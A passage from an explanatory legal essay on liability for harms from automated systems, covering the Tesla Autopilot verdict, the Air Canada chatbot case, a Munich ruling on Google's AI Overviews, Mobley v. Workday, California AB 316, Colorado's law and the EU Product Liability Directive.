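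The immunity concerns criminal offences. Compensation comes under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the insurer pay first. If a self-driving car injures a cyclist, the cyclist has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but not that anyone was careless or that the software had a defect. After paying, the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. The usual reductions apply if the cyclist was partly to blame. The insurer can also refuse or limit payment to a policyholder who altered the software without permission or knowingly skipped a safety-critical update.

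This arrangement keeps the victim out of the hardest dispute, between the insurer and the manufacturer over what the software did. It works because car insurance was already compulsory. Someone refused a loan has no comparable insurer, and must identify the right defendant and prove the case without access to the software.

The Act became law in May 2024, but none of these protections applies on the road yet, and most of the detailed rules are unfinished. *Regulating the future* (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026) describes a call for evidence in December 2025 on subjects that included users-in-charge, transition demands and insurance. In June 2026, Allchorne and colleagues noted that ministers had not listed any vehicle as automated under the 2018 Act. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026) announced a consultation on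 ten draft principles, which ran until 9 September. The government aims to have the remaining legislation in place by the second half of 2027.

The UK government's consultation document, *Automated Vehicles*, explains that the draft principles cover whether a vehicle passes the self-driving test, and that other rules will deal with returning control to a user-in-charge. Until ministers authorise a vehicle, its driver remains fully responsible for it, even if it has steering assistance.

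### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system, so under J3016 the driver must watch the road. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using it in a Model S in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside (Insurance Journal (2026)). Benavides, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Angulo, was badly injured.

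Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. McGee had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had already settled with the families, 67% responsible.

The amounts are easy to misread. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These are Tesla's share of a larger loss:

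- Total compensatory damages: about $129 million
- Tesla's 33%: about $42.6 million
- Punitive damages, against Tesla alone: $200 million
- Total for Tesla: about $242.6 million

McGee's 67% share came to about $86.4 million. Tesla doesn't have to cover it, because Florida law generally makes each party pay only for its own share of the fault. More than four-fifths of what Tesla owes is punitive damages, so the jury's view of Tesla's conduct affected the amount much more than the division of fault did.

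The level 2 label seems to have helped Tesla with the first of these. It made the driver responsible for monitoring, and the jury put two-thirds of the fault on McGee, who wasn't doing so. But the label didn't address the claims that Autopilot had a defective design and that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. A manufacturer whose main safeguard is the driver's attention has to consider what happens when that attention lapses, and the plaintiffs argued that Tesla did too little to make sure drivers kept watching and let them use the system on roads it was not designed for.

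Tesla's marketing also conflicted with the label. The plaintiffs' lawyer told the jury that the name "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. Jurors also heard about Elon Musk's public claims for the system. Tesla later objected that this was unfair, but Electrek (2026) pointed out that the company had used those claims for years to sell the feature. The British Act makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

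In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence more than supported it. Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. In July the Chamber and other business groups asked the court to vacate the verdict, objecting to what they see as a new duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Their concern is fair if juries can use hindsight to demand any safety feature, but *The T.J. Hooper* shows that American courts have long been willing to find a whole industry's practice inadequate.

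快科技 (2026), a Chinese technology site, reported that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driver-assistance systems stalled in committee in March. A law like that could let a level 2 label protect these companies from liability, which it did not do at trial.

Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the Eleventh Circuit to reverse the judgment or order a new trial. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The effect would depend on which compensatory figure the court used. Three times Tesla's own share is about $128 million, which would reduce the total it owes to about $170 million. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, more than the $200 million in punitive damages that the jury awarded,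 so Tesla would get no reduction.

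## How courts assign responsibility for automated recommendations

The jury in the Tesla case could divide the fault because the driver had looked away from the road and Tesla had designed and sold Autopilot. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer or a hiring tool ranks someone last, a court often has to decide first whose act the output was.

### From a harmful output to a defendant

A wrong output is not unlawful in itself. A claimant who wants compensation or a court order usually has to get through five steps:

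1. Identify a legal wrong, such as negligence, discrimination or a false statement that damages a reputation.
2. Attribute the output to a person or company, since software can't be a defendant.
3. Show that this party's conduct meets the test for that wrong. Negligence requires carelessness, but some other claims do not.
4. Show that the output caused the harm.
5. Overcome any defences. The court may then divide the loss between several defendants.

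Most of the argument about AI concerns the second step, and it tends to be about which legal label applies. If a court treats the software as a tool, it attributes the output to whoever used it, and the toolmaker answers only for its own failings, such as a careless design. A vendor can also be its customer's legal agent, and some laws make agents liable for what they do in that role. Or a court may treat the output as a company's own statement, which makes the company responsible for the content.

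In the refused-loan case, calling the system a "tool" suggests that the lender is responsible. If the developer were the lender's agent, the applicant might also be able to sue the developer. If "this applicant has unpaid debts" were the developer's own statement, the developer might be liable for it even though the lender's employee could have checked it.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

After their grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that travellers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims made after the trip. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back for C$1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund. One of its employees later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

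In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase was Rivers's description of an argument the airline had barely made, though the security researcher Bruce Schneier and others have since attributed it to the airline (Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*). Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot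 was just part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything there. Customers did not have to double-check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, and C$812.02 in total with interest and fees.

The finding of carelessness is the least supported part of the decision. Air Canada submitted nothing about how its chatbot worked, and Rivers did not say what reasonable care would have involved. A company that could show it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might do better. The airline also relied on contract terms that it never produced. Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision, so it has little weight as a precedent, though other companies will probably hesitate to repeat Air Canada's argument.

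### The Munich ruling on Google

A German court held Google responsible for an AI output without asking whether the company had been careless. In January 2026, a search for a publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview, the summary that Google shows with its search results. The overview began with "yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions and changing its name to avoid detection. Google's AI had apparently confused the publisher with unrelated businesses. One source it cited, a law firm's warning, didn't mention the publisher. The loan software made the same kind of mistake when it gave the applicant a stranger's debts.

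On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court I granted most of the injunction requested by the publisher and a related company. The court relied on a rule of German civil law under which someone who directly causes an unlawful interference must stop it, whether or not they were at fault (LG München I, 2026). The rule could therefore apply to Google only if it was the direct source of the statements and not just a company that helped people find them.

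The court treated the overview as Google's own content for several reasons. The AI had written it in its own words and structure, including advice on what customers should do. None of the linked pages connected the publisher with the businesses in question. Only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. Earlier German rulings had protected search engines partly because they can't check the whole internet, but Google could compare its summary with the handful of pages behind it.

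Google argued that users could follow the links, and that people generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but held that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. German courts had already applied this principle to newspaper headlines, to protect readers who see only the front page. The court added that the overview would be much less useful if users had to open every link to verify it.

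The court also based its judgment on the need to avoid a gap in legal protection, much as in SCHUFA. The publisher couldn't sue the owners of the linked websites, because they had never made the false claims, so nobody would be responsible if Google wasn't.

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the theory of liability as unusual. But the ruling is an interim injunction and awarded no damages. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats one of the banned claims, and must pay 80% of the court costs. The court refused to ban two further claims, including one that the publisher worked with a debt-collection firm, because the publisher hadn't shown that this was untrue. Google maintains that its overviews are designed to "reflect" what is already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's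 AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final when *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* was published.

The defence that failed in Munich resembles the terms in AI developers' contracts that make customers responsible for checking outputs. Those terms may protect a developer against a lender that agreed to them, but they are a weaker defence against a loan applicant, who neither agreed to them nor saw the output.

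### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. American employment discrimination laws mainly cover employers, employment agencies and the agents of employers, so Mobley had to argue that Workday, a software vendor, belonged to one of these categories.

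The first attempt failed because Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court for the Northern District of California, found that the complaint did not allege enough to treat Workday as an employment agency. Mobley then argued that Workday was the employers' agent. Before the next hearing, in May 2024, Lin sent both sides a list of questions. She noted that they agreed that a company is an employer's agent if it performs "an administrative function traditionally exercised by the employer", and asked whether rejecting a candidate before the interview was such a function (U.S. District Court, 2024).

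According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, Lin also posed a hypothetical in which a vendor sells employers a service that it knows will screen out everyone who attended a historically black college. The employers might not know this, and the vendor isn't the employer. If vendors could never be agents, there might be no one liable for the intentional discrimination.

In July 2024 Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday, the company rather than its software, acted as an agent of employers. According to Law and the Workplace (2024), she found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage". She distinguished this from software that applies an employer's own criteria by rote. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Lin did not find that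 Workday was an agent or that its software discriminated.

The theory's weak point is that, in agency law, an agent normally acts under the principal's control, and an employer that can't see how Workday's software ranks people hardly controls it. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) proposes a doctrine called "Functional Control Inversion" to address this problem and connects it to Lin's 2024 reasoning. Courts don't have to adopt that label, but the issue of control will come up again if the case reaches trial.

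On 16 May 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a collective action for age discrimination, which people over 40 can opt into. She considered Workday's use of AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" a sufficiently unified policy to justify this step (Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). Preliminary certification allows the parties to gather evidence, after which defendants typically ask the court to break up the collective and the court reviews it more strictly (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

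Lin made three more rulings in 2026:

- In March she held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees. HR Dive adds that she dismissed some claims under California law, with a chance to amend them.
- On 22 June she let the amended California claims proceed.
- In July she refused to let Workday appeal the March ruling immediately (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

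The June ruling matters most for vendors. Workday had argued that, as an agent, it could be liable only if its customers were. Lin disagreed, following a 2023 California Supreme Court decision about a company that ran medical screenings for employers. In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood quote her conclusion that Workday is "directly liable" for its own part in activities that the state's discrimination law regulates. They add that a vendor operating its tools from California may be subject to that law even when applicants live elsewhere.

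More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to dissolve it and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could only judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. Applicants reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

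This last argument, about causation, could defeat many individual claims even if Workday was an agent. The argument about recruiters is harder to assess. Recruiters make the decisions if they open every file, but if they open only the top-ranked files, as the ICO found that many managers in Britain did, the software has in practice rejected everyone else. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

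### California's AB 316 and the autonomy defence

Some legislatures have tried to rule out arguments like Air Canada's. Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, which is broad enough to include most scoring software.

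AB 316 doesn't create a new claim or make anyone automatically liable, so the applicant must still prove negligence, discrimination or some other wrong. The law, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, also preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people or companies. The California Legislature amended the bill to clarify these defences in September 2025, shortly before passing it.

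A Californian lender that relied on the false match could therefore still argue that:

- it would have refused the loan anyway because the applicant had no income (causation);
- it could not reasonably have anticipated that the software would confuse two people (foreseeability);
- the developer was more to blame, because it built the matching feature (comparative fault).

The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It may be narrower than it looks, because the second of these defences comes close to the one the legislature removed. Under the ban, a developer cannot argue that its model caused the harm autonomously, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do. Courts will have to decide how much unpredictability a company accepts by choosing to sell or use a system it knows is unpredictable.

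Connecticut has a similar rule for employers. Since 1 October 2026, employers have not been able to defend against a discrimination claim on the grounds that they used automated employment technology, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The state's human rights commission may consider an employer's anti-bias testing but does not have to.

### How Colorado divides fault

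Colorado's 2026 Act also stops companies from using automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as an excuse. It also addresses how to split the damages, which AB 316 leaves to existing law. Claimants must still prove their case under Colorado's existing discrimination laws.

If the claimant wins, the court divides the damages between the developer and the deployer by relative fault. The Act does not add joint and several liability, which lets a claimant collect the whole award from any one liable party. For example, a court might award a job candidate $100,000 and find the developer 30% at fault and a now-bankrupt employer 70%. The candidate would collect $30,000 from the developer under Colorado's rule, but could collect all $100,000 under joint and several liability.

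A developer is liable under these rules only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed, contracted for or otherwise provided for, and that the system materially influenced the decision that broke the law. A deployer remains liable for its own acts, including using a system for something the developer never intended.

This protects a developer from liability for a customer's improvised uses but gives it little reason to look into them. A developer could learn that employers routinely use its scheduling software to reject candidates and still owe nothing under this section, as long as it had not marketed, configured or contracted for that use. The General Assembly preserved liability under other state laws, so the developer could still face, for instance, a product liability claim. Neither the developer nor its customer can defend itself by showing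 that it complied with the Act's rules on notices and documents.

### When the reviewer is personally liable

Colorado divides fault between developers and deployers and assigns no share to the employee who approved the recommendation. That employee is rarely worth suing. American courts generally read the federal employment discrimination laws as making employers liable, not individual managers, although some state laws also hold people liable for helping an employer discriminate. For the refused loan, a negligence claim against either the employee or the lender would face the obstacle that the loss is purely financial, and the lender has more money.

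Doctors are more exposed because they owe their patients their own duty of care. A court typically compares a doctor's conduct with that of a reasonably competent colleague, and software doesn't change that comparison much. A doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation if a competent colleague would have noticed the mistake, or for overriding a correct one that a competent colleague would have followed. Either way, the patient must have suffered harm as a result. The doctor's employer or insurer often pays. In California, AB 316 appears to cover individual doctors too, since they are defendants who "used" AI.

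Jurors may judge people who override an AI more harshly than the legal test implies. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), about 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed version, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, and about 73% did when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. When the AI had also missed the bleed, about 50% sided with the patient, which was not clearly different from the result without AI. The participants read short summaries and did not deliberate as a real jury would, and the radiologist was wrong in every case.

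If real juries behave this way, a radiologist who thinks an alert is false still has a reason to order another scan. Legislators want reviewers to feel free to disagree with software, but reviewers will do so less often if they expect to be held liable for it. Participants tended to be more lenient when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms, so a hospital may help protect its doctors by recording its system's error rate.

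### The case for deployer liability

Schneier would treat AI systems as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their mistakes, and he thinks it should stay liable if it replaces them with AI. Otherwise, businesses would have a reason to replace writers, lawyers and doctors even when the software did worse work. Holding deployers liable gives businesses a reason to test systems before using them and to keep people where the software is unreliable.

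He also thinks liability would push Google to make its overviews more accurate. He estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong overviews a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and five trillion searches a year. That is too high because it assumes every search produces an overview, but even a small fraction of it would be a lot of errors. However, Google both builds and deploys its overviews, so the example can't show who should pay when one company builds a system and another deploys it.

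Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm, applies the same idea to hiring and argues that employers, not vendors or AI, ultimately make the decisions. A Workday spokesperson likewise told ITPro (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*) that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". Employers do control some important parts of the process. For example, only they know how many files each recruiter must get through in a day, and only they can change that number.

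### The case for developer liability

The main argument for making developers pay is that deployers usually can't repair the software. Suppose a matching fault costs each of 500 lenders $10,000 a month in compensation, and the developer could fix it for $2 million. Together the lenders lose $60 million a year, but each loses only $120,000, so none would pay for the fix alone. Liability caps in their contracts may also stop them from passing the losses back to the developer. If applicants could recover directly from the developer, it would fix the fault at once.

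Mobley's lawsuit follows this logic, since more than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software and most applicants would have no hope of suing them one by one. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, supported the agent theory in 2024. That support may not last, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to stop relying on disparate impact, the theory that a neutral-looking practice is unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. Mobley's main claims depend on disparate impact.

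Developers facing this liability might improve their products, but they might also raise prices, leave the hiring and lending markets, or define their products' intended purpose more narrowly. Employers would have less reason to check the results if someone else paid for the errors. Strict liability for defective products would strengthen the effects on both groups.

### The case for sharing it

Colorado's legislators chose to divide liability between developers and employers so that each company has a reason to fix what it controls. The developer pays for a biased model, and the employer pays for ignoring warnings about it. However, the rejected candidate may have to sit through a dispute between the two companies over their percentages of fault, and loses part of the award if one of them can't pay. Joint and several liability would shift the risk of nonpayment to the company that is still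 solvent, but it would sometimes make a company that was 10% at fault pay the whole award.

Harvard researchers Weinstock, Joseph and Zittrain propose sorting AI systems by risk and ownership, using categories from medieval English law on animals. As Farrar describes the scheme, a low-risk system with a clear owner is like a pet dog, and the owner compensates anyone it harms. A high-risk system, such as one that prioritises emergency patients, is more like a dangerous dog. It needs closer regulation, and both hospitals and manufacturers can be liable. An openly available model that thousands of people have copied and modified is like a fox. It has no owner, so there is no one to sue unless its creator acted maliciously or with extreme carelessness.

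The developer of credit-scoring software can retrain it, and the lender sets the cut-off score. Calling both of them owners doesn't settle how much each should pay.

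## Product liability and access to evidence

Product liability avoids much of the argument about whose act a wrong output was, because it depends on whether the product was safe and not on how anyone behaved. In the EU it is about to cover software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive that legislators wrote for physical goods. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. (The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products launched on that day under neither directive until a correction in May.)

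Suppose a hospital uses software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The software attaches another person's blood test to a patient's record and recommends classifying the patient as non-urgent. A nurse with the authority to disagree clicks "accept", and the delay leaves the patient with permanent heart damage. The loan software made the same kind of mistake, but the patient has very different rights from the person it harmed.

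### Defective software

Software is a product under the directive whether it runs on the hospital's own computers or in the cloud, and its developer counts as the manufacturer. The patient must prove that the software was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts consider what the public at large may expect, taking into account how the manufacturer presented the product, its foreseeable uses and whether it can keep learning after the sale.

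This test is harder to apply to statistical software than to a kettle. If the software misjudges 1% of patients and nurses working alone misjudge 3%, the hospital is safer with the software, but the patients it misjudges may still think it failed them. The directive sets no acceptable error rate. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that courts will have to decide which software faults justify compensation. The patient in the example has a fairly strong case, because people reasonably expect hospital software not to mix up two patients.

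A developer could also argue that its software only supplied information, which is not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not defective just because a health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. But the new directive's preamble mentions smoke alarms as products that can be defective if they fail to prevent damage, and a smoke alarm only warns people. Triage software seems more like a smoke alarm than a newspaper.

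An injured person can sue several kinds of company:

- the developer, or a company that sells the software under its own name;
- the maker of a defective component, such as a language model that the developer built into the product;
- the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere;
- a company that substantially modifies the software outside the developer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service;
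- a distributor that, within a month of a request, fails to name either a liable company in the EU or its own supplier.

If several parties are liable, the patient can collect the full amount from any of them. A hospital that only bought the software is not on the list, but one that built its own is a manufacturer.

Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale. Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose later. That defence no longer works if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the manufacturer controls the software. A manufacturer that can supply updates counts as having control. In the preamble to the new directive, the European Union's legislators add that a company that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for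 the harm this causes. California's AB 316, by contrast, still lets developers argue that they could not have foreseen what their AI would do.

The European developer has a narrower defence, which requires it to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. Germany keeps this defence for most products but Finland excludes it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

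Directives take effect through national laws, and many countries will be late. Germany's parliament passed its law in October. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) lists Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia as finished, and Reed Smith adds Lithuania. In late November, Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland, Romania and Slovenia had only drafts or bills. Sweden's proposed law would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). In August, Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

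Until a country writes the directive into national law, an injured person there generally cannot enforce it against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it where they can. Bulgaria's draft law would apply retroactively if parliament adopts it late.

### A careless reviewer as a third party

Under Article 13, a manufacturer owes the full amount even if a defect and "an act or omission of a third party" together caused the damage. The preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a security flaw, and describes the third party as a person other than a potentially liable company in the supply chain. The nurse fits that description, and an "omission" would naturally include failing to check a recommendation. A careless reviewer therefore probably counts as a third party, though no court has yet applied the article.

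Suppose a patient's losses come to €400,000 and a court considers the nurse 60% to blame and the software 40%. The developer would owe the patient €160,000 under a rule like Colorado's and the full €400,000 under the directive. The directive's rule would also have made Tesla liable for all of the roughly $129 million in compensatory damages in its case, because the inattentive driver was a third party to the claims of the people he hit.

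The developer could still cite the nurse's role as evidence that the software was not defective, since its manual may have required a trained person to examine every patient before accepting a recommendation. However, the legislators state in the preamble that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and that foreseeable use includes predictable lapses of concentration. Because trained doctors followed planted errors in the experiments, a developer would struggle to argue that automation bias was unforeseeable. It would have a better argument if it had tested the human check and found that it worked.

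Causation may be a more promising defence for the developer. If the nurse never saw the recommendation, or examined the patient and independently reached the same wrong conclusion, the defect may not have caused the harm, and Article 13 applies only when the defect was one of the causes. A developer is therefore in a stronger position when the reviewer made an independent mistake than when the reviewer simply accepted the recommendation.

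A court can reduce the award if the injured person was at fault. For example, a patient who ignored a symptom-checking app's advice to call an ambulance might receive less.

Contracts cannot limit what the developer owes the patient, so the liability caps common in vendors' contracts have no effect on this claim. But the prohibition protects only the injured person. Once the developer has paid, it may seek a contribution from the hospital under national law or enforce an indemnity in their contract. The patient would not have to wait while the developer and the hospital dispute what the nurse should have noticed, which could take years.

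### Injuries but not refusals

The loan applicant gets none of these advantages. According to the directive's preamble, discrimination, privacy breaches and purely financial loss do not create liability by themselves. The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property, unless it is used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. Lost income counts if it results from one of these, as when the patient is too ill to work.

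An applicant could argue that the false match corrupted data about them, which is a covered kind of damage, but lenders use credit records professionally, so that loss is excluded. Clinical depression that developed after the refusal would be covered. The applicant would still have to show that the credit-scoring software lacked the safety the public expects, which is difficult because few people regard such software as a danger to health.

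The same limit applies to AI agents. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but this no-fault liability does not cover money the agent loses.

The directive leaves other claims intact. A refused applicant may have a claim under discrimination law, and the GDPR allows compensation for losses from unlawful data processing, including some distress. But the directive's rules on evidence would not apply to those claims.

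### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive alongside the new product rules. The directive would have made it easier to prove fault-based claims that national law already allowed, without itself creating a right to compensation. It could therefore have covered discrimination and financial loss in countries whose laws compensate them.

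A court could have ordered the developer or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, even before the applicant sued, if the applicant had a plausible claim and had already asked the company for the evidence. If the company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

The court could also have presumed a causal link between a company's fault and the system's output. Suppose the developer had never properly tested its matching feature. The applicant would have had to show that this breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the score, and that the score led to the refusal. They would not have had to show how the inadequate testing produced the false match inside the software. The company could have rebutted the presumption.

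Even so, the proposal might not have helped an applicant if one of the lender's employees had approved the refusal. According to its preamble, there was no need to cover damage caused by a human assessment when the AI "only provided information or advice" that the person took into account. The Commission reasoned that victims could trace such damage to a human act in the usual way. The lender could have argued that its employee had assessed the application, and the applicant could have replied that the employee had only clicked to approve the AI's output. The withdrawn directive would therefore have brought back the question of whether a person really made the decision, which the Product Liability Directive avoids.

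The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That answer is incomplete because the AI Act contains no right to damages.

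Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. The Product Liability Directive already covers AI that injures people in that way. The case for new rules is stronger for refused loans and jobs, and perhaps for harm during testing, which *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes as part of the current debate. The directive does not apply until a system is on the market or in service, and a system that a developer is still testing may not have reached that stage.

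### Who holds the evidence

A patient or loan applicant deals with the hospital or lender, which has their file, the software's recommendation and perhaps a record of who clicked what. The developer knows how the software works and usually holds the training data, test results and other customers' complaints. Claimants often need the hospital's or lender's records to show what happened in their case, and the developer's to show why.

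A patient who sues a developer under the Product Liability Directive can ask the court to order disclosure of evidence, after presenting enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The developer must then hand over relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can require the developer to present the evidence in an easily understandable way, and the developer may have to compile new documents from its records. Reed Smith warns companies that, in many EU countries, disclosure could include advice from their in-house lawyers.

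Judges can protect trade secrets where necessary, for example by limiting who may attend a hearing. In the lobbying register of the Bundestag (2026), the German industry federation BDI asks for stronger protection and a restrictive reading of the new rules. It objects that the reform tilts liability against industry and risks abusive claims.

These orders bind only the parties to the lawsuit. The directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties or before proceedings begin. If the patient sues only the developer, national law determines whether the hospital must produce its records. The patient may have to sue the hospital for negligence as well, partly to see those records.

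Because disclosure may not be enough, courts must sometimes presume what the patient cannot prove. They presume that a product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the relevant evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

Attaching one patient's blood test to another's record might well qualify as an obvious malfunction, if the patient can show that it happened. The court also presumes that an established defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

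The directive also eases the burden of proof when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The patient then only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the patient does not have to explain how the AI works to show that proof is difficult. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows this.

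The developer can rebut each of these presumptions. It might produce test results showing that the software was accurate, or records showing that the hospital's laboratory mislabelled the blood sample.

The AI Act's logging rules, which cover emergency triage and credit scoring, should eventually supply some of this evidence. Developers and deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. The logs are mainly for companies and regulators to monitor the system, and the Act gives affected people no right to see them.

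Under the Product Liability Directive, a product without legally required logging is presumed defective. But a company can lawfully delete the logs after six months, while an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. If a patient first consults a lawyer after a year, the logs may already have been deleted.

### Explaining an automated decision

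People refused credit can use the GDPR to obtain an explanation from whoever made the automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice set out what that explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth about €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her finances automatically and found them not good enough. The agency did not want to reveal its method.

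The court held that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data. It could not just send her a mathematical formula, which she could not be expected to understand, or a detailed account of every step. But it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. In the loan case, the lender could explain that the applicant scored 480, needed 600, and would have scored 640 without three unpaid debts. An applicant with no unpaid debts would then see the mistake.

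The agency could not refuse just by claiming trade secrecy. It had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the secret against the customer's right of access and decide how much she should see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would endanger a trade secret, and the court ruled that a country could not decide the outcome in advance like this.

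The judgment works well when, as in SCHUFA, the agency that calculated the score must also explain it. A lender that runs licensed software must usually explain the score itself but may not know which factors lowered it, so it needs a contract that requires the developer to supply this information.

The applicant might also lose this right if the lender's employee had genuinely reviewed the application. Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of that gap because it also covers decisions with human involvement. It applies to decisions that deployers base on the output of most high-risk systems, if they significantly affect someone in a way the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Applicants probably cannot rely on Article 86 until the high-risk rules apply.

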